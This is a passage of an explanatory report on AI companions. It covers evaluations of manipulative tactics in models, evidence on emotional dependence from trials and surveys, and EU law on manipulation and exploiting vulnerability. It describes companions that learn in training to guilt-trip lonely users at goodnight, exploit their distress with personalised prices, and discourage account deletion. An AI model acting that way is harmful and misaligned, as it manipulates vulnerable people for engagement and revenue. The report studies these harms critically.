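Flattery was among the most common tactics. Emotional blackmail was rare, but it was most strongly linked to simulated users giving in. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, had average total scores above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although it is about as capable as those four, so a model can apparently become more capable without becoming more manipulative. Changing DeepSeek-V3.2's instructions changed its tactics considerably, so companies have good reason to check what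 their own instructions encourage.

A test that gives the model a hidden objective measures how far the model will go when someone gives it a reason to manipulate people, so it isn't well suited to finding manipulation that nobody intended. An AI companion could do well on such a test and still have learned to make lonely people feel guilty when they say goodnight.

To find that habit, a company should test the system without a hidden objective and vary the user. For example, hundreds of invented users, some cheerful and busy and others grieving or alone, could say goodnight in the same words, and the company could compare the replies. It should judge the system by the group it treats worst rather than by the average, because the average improves in the example with the 2%. It should also repeat the test during training, since Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits can appear within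 a few rounds.

The company could also change the score so that the companion gets no credit for what users do after they say goodbye but still loses points for annoying them. The guilt-inducing message would then score −1 with most users and 0 with the rest, which would remove the incentive to keep the woman up tonight. But if the company still rewards the companion when she comes back tomorrow, training could reinforce guilt-inducing messages that make her more likely to return.

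## When attachment to an AI system becomes harmful dependence

Many people ring a sister or a friend every evening, and nobody worries about them. A woman who talks to an AI companion every evening may be doing much the same thing, or she may have tried to stop and found that she can't. The company's usage figures could look the same in both cases.

### Use, reliance, attachment and dependence

Someone uses an AI companion if she talks to it, for whatever reason. She relies on it emotionally if she turns to it for comfort or to calm herself down. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues don't regard such reliance as a problem in itself. She is attached to the companion if she feels close to it and would miss it. She is emotionally dependent on it only if her reliance is hard to reduce and crowds out other parts of her life.

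Heavy use, attachment and dependence don't always go together. A novelist may use a chatbot for six hours a day and feel nothing for it. A retired man may be very fond of his AI companion and still forget about it for two weeks when his grandchildren visit, so he is attached without being dependent. People can also depend on something they have stopped liking, as many smokers do.

Most of the proposed markers of dependence come from research on addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses six markers that the psychologist Mark Griffiths identified. The activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood and leaves them feeling bad when they stop. They need more and more of it, it conflicts with the rest of their life, and they go back to it after trying to cut down.

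Several signs of dependence also describe being in love. Couples often think about each other constantly and are miserable apart, so distress when a user stops using an AI companion is weak evidence of harmful dependence by itself. Failed attempts to cut down are better evidence because they show that the user wants to use the companion less. Lost sleep, missed work and neglected friends are also better evidence because they harm her even if she is happy with the companion.

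Kirk and colleagues add a marker that is harder to mistake for fondness, a gap between "wanting" something and "liking" it. Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure something gives and "wanting" for the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, and a person then keeps going back to something that pleases her less and less. This marker needs to be used with care, since people also make themselves go to the gym without enjoying it. In such cases, the test is whether the activity does them any good.

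Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) describes a scale whose items on emotional dependence include "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" and "I regard this AI as my emotional companion". A contented user who could easily stop using the AI might well agree with the second statement.

### Why time spent is a poor measure

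Surveys suggest that companies would misclassify many people if they treated heavy users as dependent. They may be inclined to do so because time spent is the easiest thing for them to record.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People for whom the chatbot was a bigger part of daily life reported higher wellbeing on average, but those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they also used it intensively. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, but problematic use was one of the factors that helped explain it.

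*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in Guangzhou, distinguishes use from dependence most clearly. People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for frequency of use.

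Kirk and colleagues' trial supports the same point. All the participants had the same schedule of short conversations, but those who talked to relationship-seeking models became more attached than those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones, so the length of the conversations can't explain the difference.

The time of day can still be informative, because an hour of conversation at three in the morning before work replaces sleep, while an hour at eight in the evening may replace television. A company that wanted to find dependent users would learn more from when people talk, and from whether they have broken a limit they set themselves, than from their total weekly hours.

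### Trials of a month or less

The best evidence about how AI companions affect people comes from randomized trials, because lonely people in them can't choose their own group.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, is one of the largest studies of this subject. For four weeks, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

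None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in, but they may have used it more because they were already having a bad month. OpenAI gives the same caution in its summary of the trial.

This result is reassuring about personal conversations and friendly voices, at least over four weeks. It is less informative about the effects of chatbot use itself, because every group used a chatbot. Fang and colleagues report that participants were less lonely on average at the end, but we can't tell whether ChatGPT was the reason.

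*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws a bolder conclusion from the same trial. It argues that seeking emotional support from AI is path-dependent, meaning that early good experiences lead people to seek more of it. It cites a substantial shift in preferences among participants who had personal or open-ended conversations, even though nobody had instructed ChatGPT to act as an emotional supporter. That shift is a plausible first step towards dependence, but good experiences also change people's preferences for ordinary things, and a changed preference doesn't show that anyone would find it hard to change back.

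To study short-term relief, De Freitas and colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after a conversation with an AI companion (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2024). The companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study in the same paper, people felt less lonely after each use. Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help them.

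So the comfort is real, at least for a while. A good product would have this effect, but so would a habit-forming one, because people tend to repeat whatever relieves a bad feeling. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the relief leads to lasting improvement.

In a trial described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Li, Folk and colleagues assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another randomly chosen student or write a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But students have thousands of potential friends nearby, so the comparison with a human stranger may be less relevant to someone who is housebound.

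### Wanting more and liking less

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the only one of these designed to test whether wanting and liking separate. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so.

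Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants' sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with more relationship-seeking models. At the end of the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Yet participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, which one wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship.

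Talking with relationship-seeking models every weekday for a month had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, compared with talking with relationship-avoiding ones. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference is tiny, but it is surprising that talking about personal problems didn't help more than talking about government policy.

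Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their wanting and liking had changed. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. This figure is hard to interpret because about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if each measure were equally likely to rise or fall and the two were unrelated.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person in every 23 (4 percentage points) showed the pattern after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who talked to a relationship-seeking model and also discussed emotional topics, about one more in every 11 (9 percentage points) showed it than among people who talked to a relationship-avoiding model about other topics. Increases of this size would affect a great many people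 if they held across a product with millions of users.

Still, the pattern is at most an early sign of dependence. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, and people are often sad on the last day of a holiday even if they have stopped enjoying it. The pattern also doesn't show whether anyone had tried to cut down their use or was losing sleep.

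### Whether loneliness or the companion comes first

Trials are short, so researchers rely on surveys for effects that take longer to appear. Surveys have a serious problem because lonely people are more likely to seek out AI companions in the first place.

Suppose that AI companions have no effect on loneliness. In a town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely, and 30% of them use a companion, compared with 10% of everyone else. That makes 60 users who are lonely and 80 who aren't. A survey would find that 43% of users and 16% of non-users are lonely, and a careless reader would conclude that companions make people lonely.

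Something like this probably explains part of what Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found on Character.AI. Users with fewer close friends and relatives were somewhat more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and people with small networks also tended to have lower wellbeing. The researchers could adjust for network size, but not for every reason someone might be unhappy and want company.

Folk and Dunn followed the same people over time in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026. Over a year, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia took at least one of four surveys, and 979 took all four (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included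 asking for advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

The second finding is the worrying one, but the evidence for it is weaker. It came from a single question about emotional isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a significant loss of connection. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that social connection is a more stable trait, so one would expect it to change less. That may explain the difference, but the analysis was exploratory, and the single-question result could also be a fluke.

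A third factor could produce the same sequence. A man who is slowly becoming depressed might feel isolated in January, talk to a chatbot more by May and feel worse still by September, without the chatbot having caused any of it. Folk and Dunn asked about upheavals such as breakups and moving house, and these weren't followed by more chatbot use. That makes sudden misfortune a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

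In their year-long follow-up of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues examined how companion chatbots might do harm. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. This fits the idea that companion chatbots displace human company.

The estimated effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through reduced in-person contact is very small. Each standard deviation of more intense use was associated with about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of more contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying these gives a wellbeing loss of roughly 0.02 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues also measured chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing at the same follow-up, so people may have turned to the chatbot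 because they were seeing less of their friends.

By contrast, *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher wellbeing than other people, with the biggest difference among the loneliest. That result has the opposite selection problem, since people usually stop using a companion they find unhelpful.

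Together, the surveys make it fairly clear that loneliness leads people to use AI companions. It is much less certain that the companions then make them lonelier, and any average effect looks small. A few users could still be severely dependent even if the average effect is small, so their own accounts matter.

### Teenagers, addiction and the loss of a companion

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and selected those that seemed to come from teenagers and concern attachment to AI or overuse of it. The posters described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations. They also described neglected schoolwork, an AI companion taking the place of friends, and emotional dependence.

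These accounts cover several of the stronger markers of dependence, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, and teenagers who chat briefly and without trouble have little reason to post about it. Nobody verified the writers' ages, which a language model inferred from clues such as mentions of parents and exams.

Shen, Huang and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and distinguished three types. Some people got lost in role-playing stories. Others became dependent on a chatbot as a companion, and a third group couldn't stop asking it questions. In all three types, people could get exactly what they wanted from the chatbot with almost no effort, which the researchers call the "AI Genie" phenomenon.

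The distinction is useful in practice because substitution may work better for people addicted to role-play than for the other two types. It also means that only some chatbot addiction is emotional dependence in the sense that matters here. Someone who stays up until four asking about Roman aqueducts has a problem without being emotionally attached to the chatbot.

Critics doubt that chatbot addiction is a useful diagnosis, because there is little evidence of people suffering serious impairment. Shen, Huang and colleagues answer that users, like people with other addictions, report conflict with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. This is only partly convincing, because the researchers chose posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction, so it isn't surprising that the symptoms matched. But the posts do show that some people experience their use this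 way, and someone who has deleted an app four times can have a legitimate complaint even without a diagnosis.

Users' reactions to losing a companion show how attached they can become. When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, many users grieved, even though the app still worked and the companions kept their names. A later study of the episode by De Freitas and colleagues found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that those who felt this were more likely to mourn the companion. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar reaction when another companion app, Soulmate, closed. Some users reported anxiety and trouble sleeping as well as grief.

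This grief does not prove dependence. A widow grieves because she loved her husband, and nobody concludes that the marriage was an addiction. To show that Replika's users were dependent, one would want to know how they were living before the change and whether they still could not sleep or work some months later.

People may also replace a lost AI companion more easily than they expect. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 companion users talked to a plain, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, they began to see it more the way they saw their own companions. They still had those companions, so the study didn't test how people respond to losing one. But if attachment transfers this readily, a user who loses one companion may recover quickly and remain just as dependent on AI companionship in general.

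### Detecting overreliance in conversations

If dependence shows in what people write, a company could look for it without using questionnaires. Nguyen and colleagues built a taxonomy for this purpose. They call emotional reliance "overreliance" when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces a person's autonomy. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that may indicate overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. A separate list has 35 kinds of harm, so researchers can check whether the behaviours and harms occur together.

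Three to five people coded each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. At least one of the coded behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, and harm appeared in 12 (10.5%). Five conversations contained about 61% of the messages that showed the behaviours.

The 63% figure is not a rate of dependence. The most common behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, as when one user asked about its "life as a spy". Users sought comfort from the AI itself, which the researchers code as emotional dependence, in only 16 of the 114 conversations (14%).

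The link between overreliance and harm is also partly definitional, because the list of harms includes "dependency", the one that most often accompanied emotional dependence. Negative emotions also count as harms if they arise from the conversation. One user felt bad because talking to her chatbot made her realise that she shouldn't have mocked her boyfriend's interests, though talking to a good friend might have had the same effect.

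Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three open language models could find the behaviours. Each model saw a message with up to five messages on either side. The researchers scored the results from 0 to 1 and counted 0.70 as satisfactory if the model also did well enough on messages without the behaviour. At least one version of the detector reached this standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best score for emotional dependence was 0.78.

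In the tests, one message in five showed the behaviour, but in the full set of conversations only about 1.4% of users' messages showed emotional dependence. Suppose that in the test a detector finds 80% of the true examples and is right about 80% of the messages it flags. It would then wrongly flag 5% of the messages that don't show the behaviour. The table shows what would happen if it made errors at the same rate in ordinary use.

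| | Test, 1,000 messages | Ordinary use, 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages showing emotional dependence | 200 | 140 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 112 |
| Wrongly flagged | 40 | 493 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 19% |

The real figure might be better, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other test messages difficult. A company could also wait for a pattern across many messages, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. But locking anyone out of an app because of a single flag would be unwise. A wrong flag does little damage if the companion only asks the user what she thinks before giving its own opinion.

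More fundamentally, the detectors failed completely on the two rarest behaviours, saying that one no longer needs to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. These are close to the strongest markers of dependence. Compulsive return appeared only once in the data and would be hard to see in a transcript anyway. Where the conversations had usable dates, the median history covered about a tenth of a day, far too short to show someone trying to stop and coming back.

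A company has each user's full history and login times, so it could detect harmful dependence much better than outside researchers could. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company might also use the same signals to increase engagement. A list of users who find it hard to leave would also be valuable to anyone selling annual subscriptions.

### When harmful dependence is also exploitation

A man could lose sleep and friends over an open model he runs on his own laptop without anyone exploiting him. Dependence involves exploitation only if somebody gains from it and could reduce it. A pharmacist earns money from patients who become dependent on a strong painkiller, but she doesn't exploit them if nothing weaker controls their pain and she helps them to stop when they can.

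If Folk and Dunn are right that social use of chatbots makes people feel more isolated, that is a reason for concern about chatbots in general, but it doesn't show that a particular company profits from the isolation. Some people in their study were probably asking a general-purpose assistant for advice, on a subscription they would have kept anyway.

Happy customers also renew, so showing that a company gains from dependence would require separating dependence from satisfaction. The company could ask users whether they wanted to use the app less, then compare spending between those who said yes and those who said no. If a large share of its income came from people who said yes, the company would be earning money from their difficulty in stopping. None of the trials and surveys above includes this evidence, because researchers can measure loneliness without a company's help but can't see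 its accounts.

There is better evidence that companies can reduce attachment. Kirk and colleagues reduced it by changing the strength of a single adjustment inside the model, and participants found the relationship-avoiding versions just as helpful. Attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that level. Companies may have ended up there simply because users like friendly models, but they could choose a different setting.

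The coldest version of an AI system isn't necessarily the best for users. About 16% of people who said a final goodbye to the most relationship-avoiding model felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Suddenly making a companion distant could also cause the kind of distress that Replika's users felt. Reducing dependence may mean keeping the warmth and changing what happens when a user tries to leave.

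Failed attempts to cut down on use may be the marker of dependence that best reveals exploitation. A company can see them in its own records when users reopen deleted accounts or override bedtime limits they set themselves. It gains when these attempts fail, and it can often make them easier with little effort. Yet in 2025 Character.AI warned people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", according to Shen, Huang and colleagues. Most users could ignore this message, but it probably has the most effect on someone who is deleting her account for the third time. The company could show her a plain confirmation button instead.

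The woman in the running case has talked to her companion most evenings for several months, but that alone doesn't make her dependent. She may sleep well, see her friends at weekends and enjoy the conversations. But suppose she had deleted the app twice since the spring and come back each time. If the companion then told her that it would be hurt when she said goodnight, the company would be profiting from her difficulty in quitting, which it could see in its records and could easily have reduced.

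## Laws against exploiting vulnerability and inferring emotion

When a telephonist called Ms Cresswell divorced Mr Potter, she signed over her share of their house in return for release from the mortgage. Two years later he sold the house at a profit of £1,400. She sued for half of the profit and won.

In *Cresswell v Potter*, Mr Justice Megarry used three tests from a Victorian case. The seller had to be "poor and ignorant", the price had to be far too low, and the seller must have had no independent advice. If all three tests were met, the buyer had to show that the deal was fair. Megarry accepted that Ms Cresswell's job as a telephonist needed plenty of skill, but he thought she was ignorant about transferring property, which was what mattered. She had nobody on her side, although Mr Potter had a solicitor and an inquiry agent.

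Lawyers call such a deal an unconscionable bargain. This doctrine is close to the unfair-exchange view, because the court considers the price as well as the seller's weakness. A related doctrine, undue influence, is closer to the dependence view. In 1887 the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a woman who had given her property to a religious sisterhood while under a vow to obey its superior. Nobody had cheated her, but the judges thought the superior's influence tainted the gifts. She still lost, because she had waited years to ask for them back. DiPaola and Calo mention that American courts hear similar claims about wills that people change late in life.

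A user of an AI companion could argue that the company had gained this kind of influence over her, but few people would go to court over a $15-a-month subscription. Both doctrines also work by undoing a transaction, so they don't help a user whose only harm is lost sleep.

### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

Megarry judged Ms Cresswell's weakness by what she was doing at the time, but legislators more often protect a fixed group. The main American law on children's online privacy, for example, stops protecting children when they turn 13.

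Ryan Calo has long argued that vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances as well as their group, and that it varies in degree. He and DiPaola adopt the philosopher Florencia Luna's description of vulnerability as "a layer and not a label". Their main example is the order that Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, issued against Replika in February 2023. The Garante was worried about children, and its order did not account for the adults who were distressed when Luka responded to it by removing erotic roleplay.

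Limiting protection to fixed groups has advantages. A company can check a customer's age, and it knows in advance what the law requires. A general duty to protect anyone who is temporarily distressed would be much vaguer, and companies might have to monitor everyone's mood to comply. But this objection is weak when a company already estimates moods to sell things, because if it can detect a user's distress when setting her price, it can also detect it to comply with the law.

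### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI outright since February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a use is illegal if it meets four conditions:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.
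4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, is the most detailed guide to what the conditions mean. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

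In the Commission's view, the second condition does not require human intent, although it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The Commission takes the word to describe techniques that are designed to, or objectively aim to, undermine people's free choice, and a system can use these without any human wanting it to. One of its examples is a system that learns to manipulate because manipulative replies earn better ratings in training. Williams and colleagues produced this result with simulated users. The Commission excuses incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. This is close to Ferguson's view that a company can be exploiting people without realising what its product does, if it is to blame for not realising.

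According to the Commission, the ban can also cover an influence that people notice but can't resist, so a guilt trip isn't exempt merely because the user recognises it. The Commission therefore disagrees with philosophers who think that manipulation must be hidden.

For the third condition, the Commission borrows from consumer law and asks how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. But where manipulation is highly personalised, the Commission allows regulators to consider a specific individual instead. This matters for AI companions because a message that would influence hardly anyone else may work very well on the person who receives it.

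The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Act doesn't define significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission tells regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't qualify. Psychological harm can build up slowly. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encouraging addiction-like behaviour that could lead to suicide or violence.

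In another example, a wellness chatbot leads users to exercise without rest or water, and somebody has a heart attack. The provider is liable even if it wanted only to keep people healthy, unless it took suitable precautions. In a further example, a company designs a chatbot's advertisements to exploit users' emotional dependence and push them into financial decisions that seriously harm them. The Commission thinks such a system would probably be illegal.

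### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. A regulator must show that the system materially distorts behaviour and is at least reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but doesn't have to show that it uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

The Commission's examples include a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing, and a therapeutic chatbot that gets people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. It takes "social or economic situation" to mean belonging to a vulnerable group, such as people in extreme poverty or a religious minority. Loneliness doesn't count because anyone can experience it.

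The Commission defines "exploitation" as using a vulnerability in a way that harms the vulnerable person or someone else. This is narrower than most of the philosophical accounts. Locke's captain was better off with the overpriced anchor, so on this definition the seller didn't exploit him. A company likewise doesn't exploit a poor user if it overcharges her for something that still leaves her better off.

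Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the ban's whole approach because it assumes that people outside the listed groups can look after themselves. But AI systems can find weaknesses specific to one person, or to one person at one moment. Researchers have used AI to detect tiredness and anxiety, for example, and a seller could use the same methods to choose when to make a pitch. A legal standard based on the average person ignores these individual weaknesses.

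Cohen was writing about the 2021 draft, and legislators have since widened both bans. The draft ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. The ban now also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, which the Commission says often exploit "situational factors". Exploiting a momentary weakness can therefore be illegal under Article 5(1)(a) even if the victim belongs to no listed group.

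Much of the objection still applies. Legislators added social and economic situation to the list of vulnerabilities, but Cohen had already considered that change and thought it did not affect the argument. The final ban on exploiting vulnerability would protect a woman because she is poor, but not a well-paid woman whose husband died last week. A lawyer who wanted to help the widow would also have to prove that the company used a manipulative technique.

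### Inferring emotion at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban responds to the imbalance of power in these places and to doubts about whether the technology works. A call centre can't use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger, and a school can't use them to monitor its pupils' attention.

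The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. Physical states such as tiredness and illness don't count as emotions, so a bus company may use a camera to check whether a driver is falling asleep. The ban also doesn't protect customers, so the same call centre may analyse the voices of people who ring up to complain.

Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) stresses that the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which is its most important limit for AI companions. Biometric data includes faces, voices and typing rhythm, but not the meaning of what someone types. An employer that gave its staff a companion that detected distress in their voices would probably break the law unless the purpose was medical. The ban wouldn't apply if the companion detected distress by reading their messages.

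This is an odd place to draw the line. Faces and voices are unreliable guides to what people feel, whereas someone who writes that she has had a terrible day has told the system directly. Banning the unreliable methods makes sense if the worry is that employers will misjudge their staff, but an employer who wants to take advantage of staff may find what they write more useful.

### Amendments and enforcement

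The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, with the Council giving its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments added two bans to Article 5, neither of which concerns emotional influence. Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal to supply or use AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

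National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain to them. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined the maker of a companion app for manipulation or exploiting vulnerability. The Commission advises reading the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, which may make regulators reluctant to start with an uncertain case.

### Proving that a chatbot caused harm

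In 2023 a Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) asks whether a case like this would fall under Article 5(1)(a) and doubts that anyone could prove it.

Purpose would be hard to prove, because the company wanted an engaging product and gained nothing from a user's death. Causation would be harder still, because the man was already in despair. Each conversation may also have looked harmless or abstract, so a regulator would have to show their combined effect.

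Krook does see some grounds for optimism. After several widely reported cases, companies can hardly call such harm unforeseeable. In Britain, a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended thousands of images and videos about depression and self-harm to her. The finding suggests that investigators can attribute harm to a long series of items, even if no single one would have been enough to cause it.

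The Commission's reading of the Act removes some of the difficulties Krook raises. If a technique's effect is enough, a regulator doesn't need to show what the company intended. Harm also needs only to be reasonably likely, so a regulator could examine whether a chatbot makes serious harm more common among thousands of users, without having to establish why one man died.

But that would require good evidence about thousands of users, and the best trials don't clearly show serious harm. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a relationship-seeking model increased attachment but had no detectable effect on emotional health. A company could cite this result in its defence. A regulator might reply that a month is too short and that averages hide the worst cases, but it would need the company's records to show this.

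### The four replies under Article 5

The woman in the running case is lonely and distressed, but that doesn't put her in a group that Article 5(1)(b) protects. If she were very old, poor or chronically ill with depression, the ban might cover her, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm. The ban on inferring emotions doesn't apply either, because she is at home and the system learned about her mood from what she typed, so only the ban on manipulation could still apply.

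| Reply | Manipulative or deceptive technique? | What significant harm would take |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Comforts her and lets her go | No | Nothing in this reply would cause it |
| (b) Offers voice calls at $10 | Perhaps, if the system chose the moment because she was distressed | Repeated purchases that she can't afford |
| (c) Offers them at $15 | Perhaps, because she assumes that everyone pays the same | A surcharge large enough to damage her finances |
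| (d) Says it will be hurt if she leaves | Probably | Months of lost sleep, or severe dependence |

The law doesn't prohibit any of the four replies if they occur on a single evening. The surcharge (c) is the most striking case, because it is the most clearly wrong on the unfair-exchange view. Even the combined small losses of many users wouldn't make it illegal. The Commission tells regulators to consider how many people a practice affects, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be significant.

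The companion's claim that it will be hurt (d) is more likely to become illegal with repetition. One late night is a short-term, reversible harm, but the Commission accepts that such harms can be significant if they happen often, and it mentions insomnia among the effects of addictive design. If the companion said this every night for a year to a woman who kept deleting the app and coming back, a regulator would have a plausible case.

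Article 5 is mostly what the legal scholar Samuel Bray calls a harm rule, which forbids people to cause harm and punishes them if they do. DiPaola and Calo would prefer more "power rules", which change how much power each side has beforehand. For example, a law that punishes armed robbers is a harm rule, while a law that makes late-night shops install bulletproof windows is a power rule. For AI companions, they suggest letting people pay a higher price once instead of subscribing, so that the company gains less from keeping them online. They also suggest requiring companies to keep supporting features people become attached to, or to plan from the start how to withdraw them.

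An advantage of a power rule is that nobody needs to prove how a conversation affected a particular person. But a single payment would protect users only if the company had no other way to profit from their time. A company that also sold advertising or virtual gifts would still have a reason to keep the woman up.

### What EU consumer law adds

European consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it covers some practices that Article 5 doesn't. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision she wouldn't otherwise have taken.

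Courts deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. This test would cover the insurance salesman who visits a widower on the evening after the funeral. It partly meets Cohen's objection because it protects people at a particular moment, whatever group they belong to. It is less clear whether one bad day is serious enough, so the company might still be allowed to time its ten-dollar offer (b) to the woman's mood.

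A more specific rule applies to the surcharge (c). Since 2022, a trader selling online in the EU has had to tell customers when it has used automated decision-making to personalise a price. The woman would learn that the fifteen-dollar price had been personalised for her. The company wouldn't have to add that other people pay ten, or that it had charged her more because she was upset. Many users would probably click past a short notice, but a company might hesitate to display one in the middle of an intimate conversation.

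The directive also lists practices that are always illegal, including telling a customer that the trader's job or livelihood will be at risk if she doesn't buy. A companion that says it will be hurt (d) uses much the same tactic. The rule doesn't literally apply, since the woman isn't buying anything, but a court could still find the companion's remark aggressive. The Commission's 2021 guidance interprets consumers' decisions broadly, to include continuing to use a service.

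European consumer groups think these rules need updating. According to BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), the directive relies on an outdated model and lacks force in digital settings, and enforcement is poorly suited to psychological harm. In tests described in the same report, Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. Courts assume that the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, which is a poor description of someone confiding in an app late at night.

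The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) counted 276 dark patterns in five of the most popular companion apps, an average of about 55 per app. Dark patterns are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. The count suggests that existing law hasn't deterred companies from using these designs, but it doesn't show how many of them were illegal.

The EU's Digital Services Act bans manipulative design on online platforms, which it defines as services that spread their users' content to the public, as social networks do. A private conversation with an AI companion doesn't fit this definition, but a public library of user-created characters might.

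The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill such gaps. In 2025 it consulted the public about dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses, and it scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before it becomes law, so it won't bind companies for some time. It could most help users like the woman in the running case by banning prices and offers based on an estimate of distress, without requiring proof of serious harm.

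### Data protection and the Replika fine

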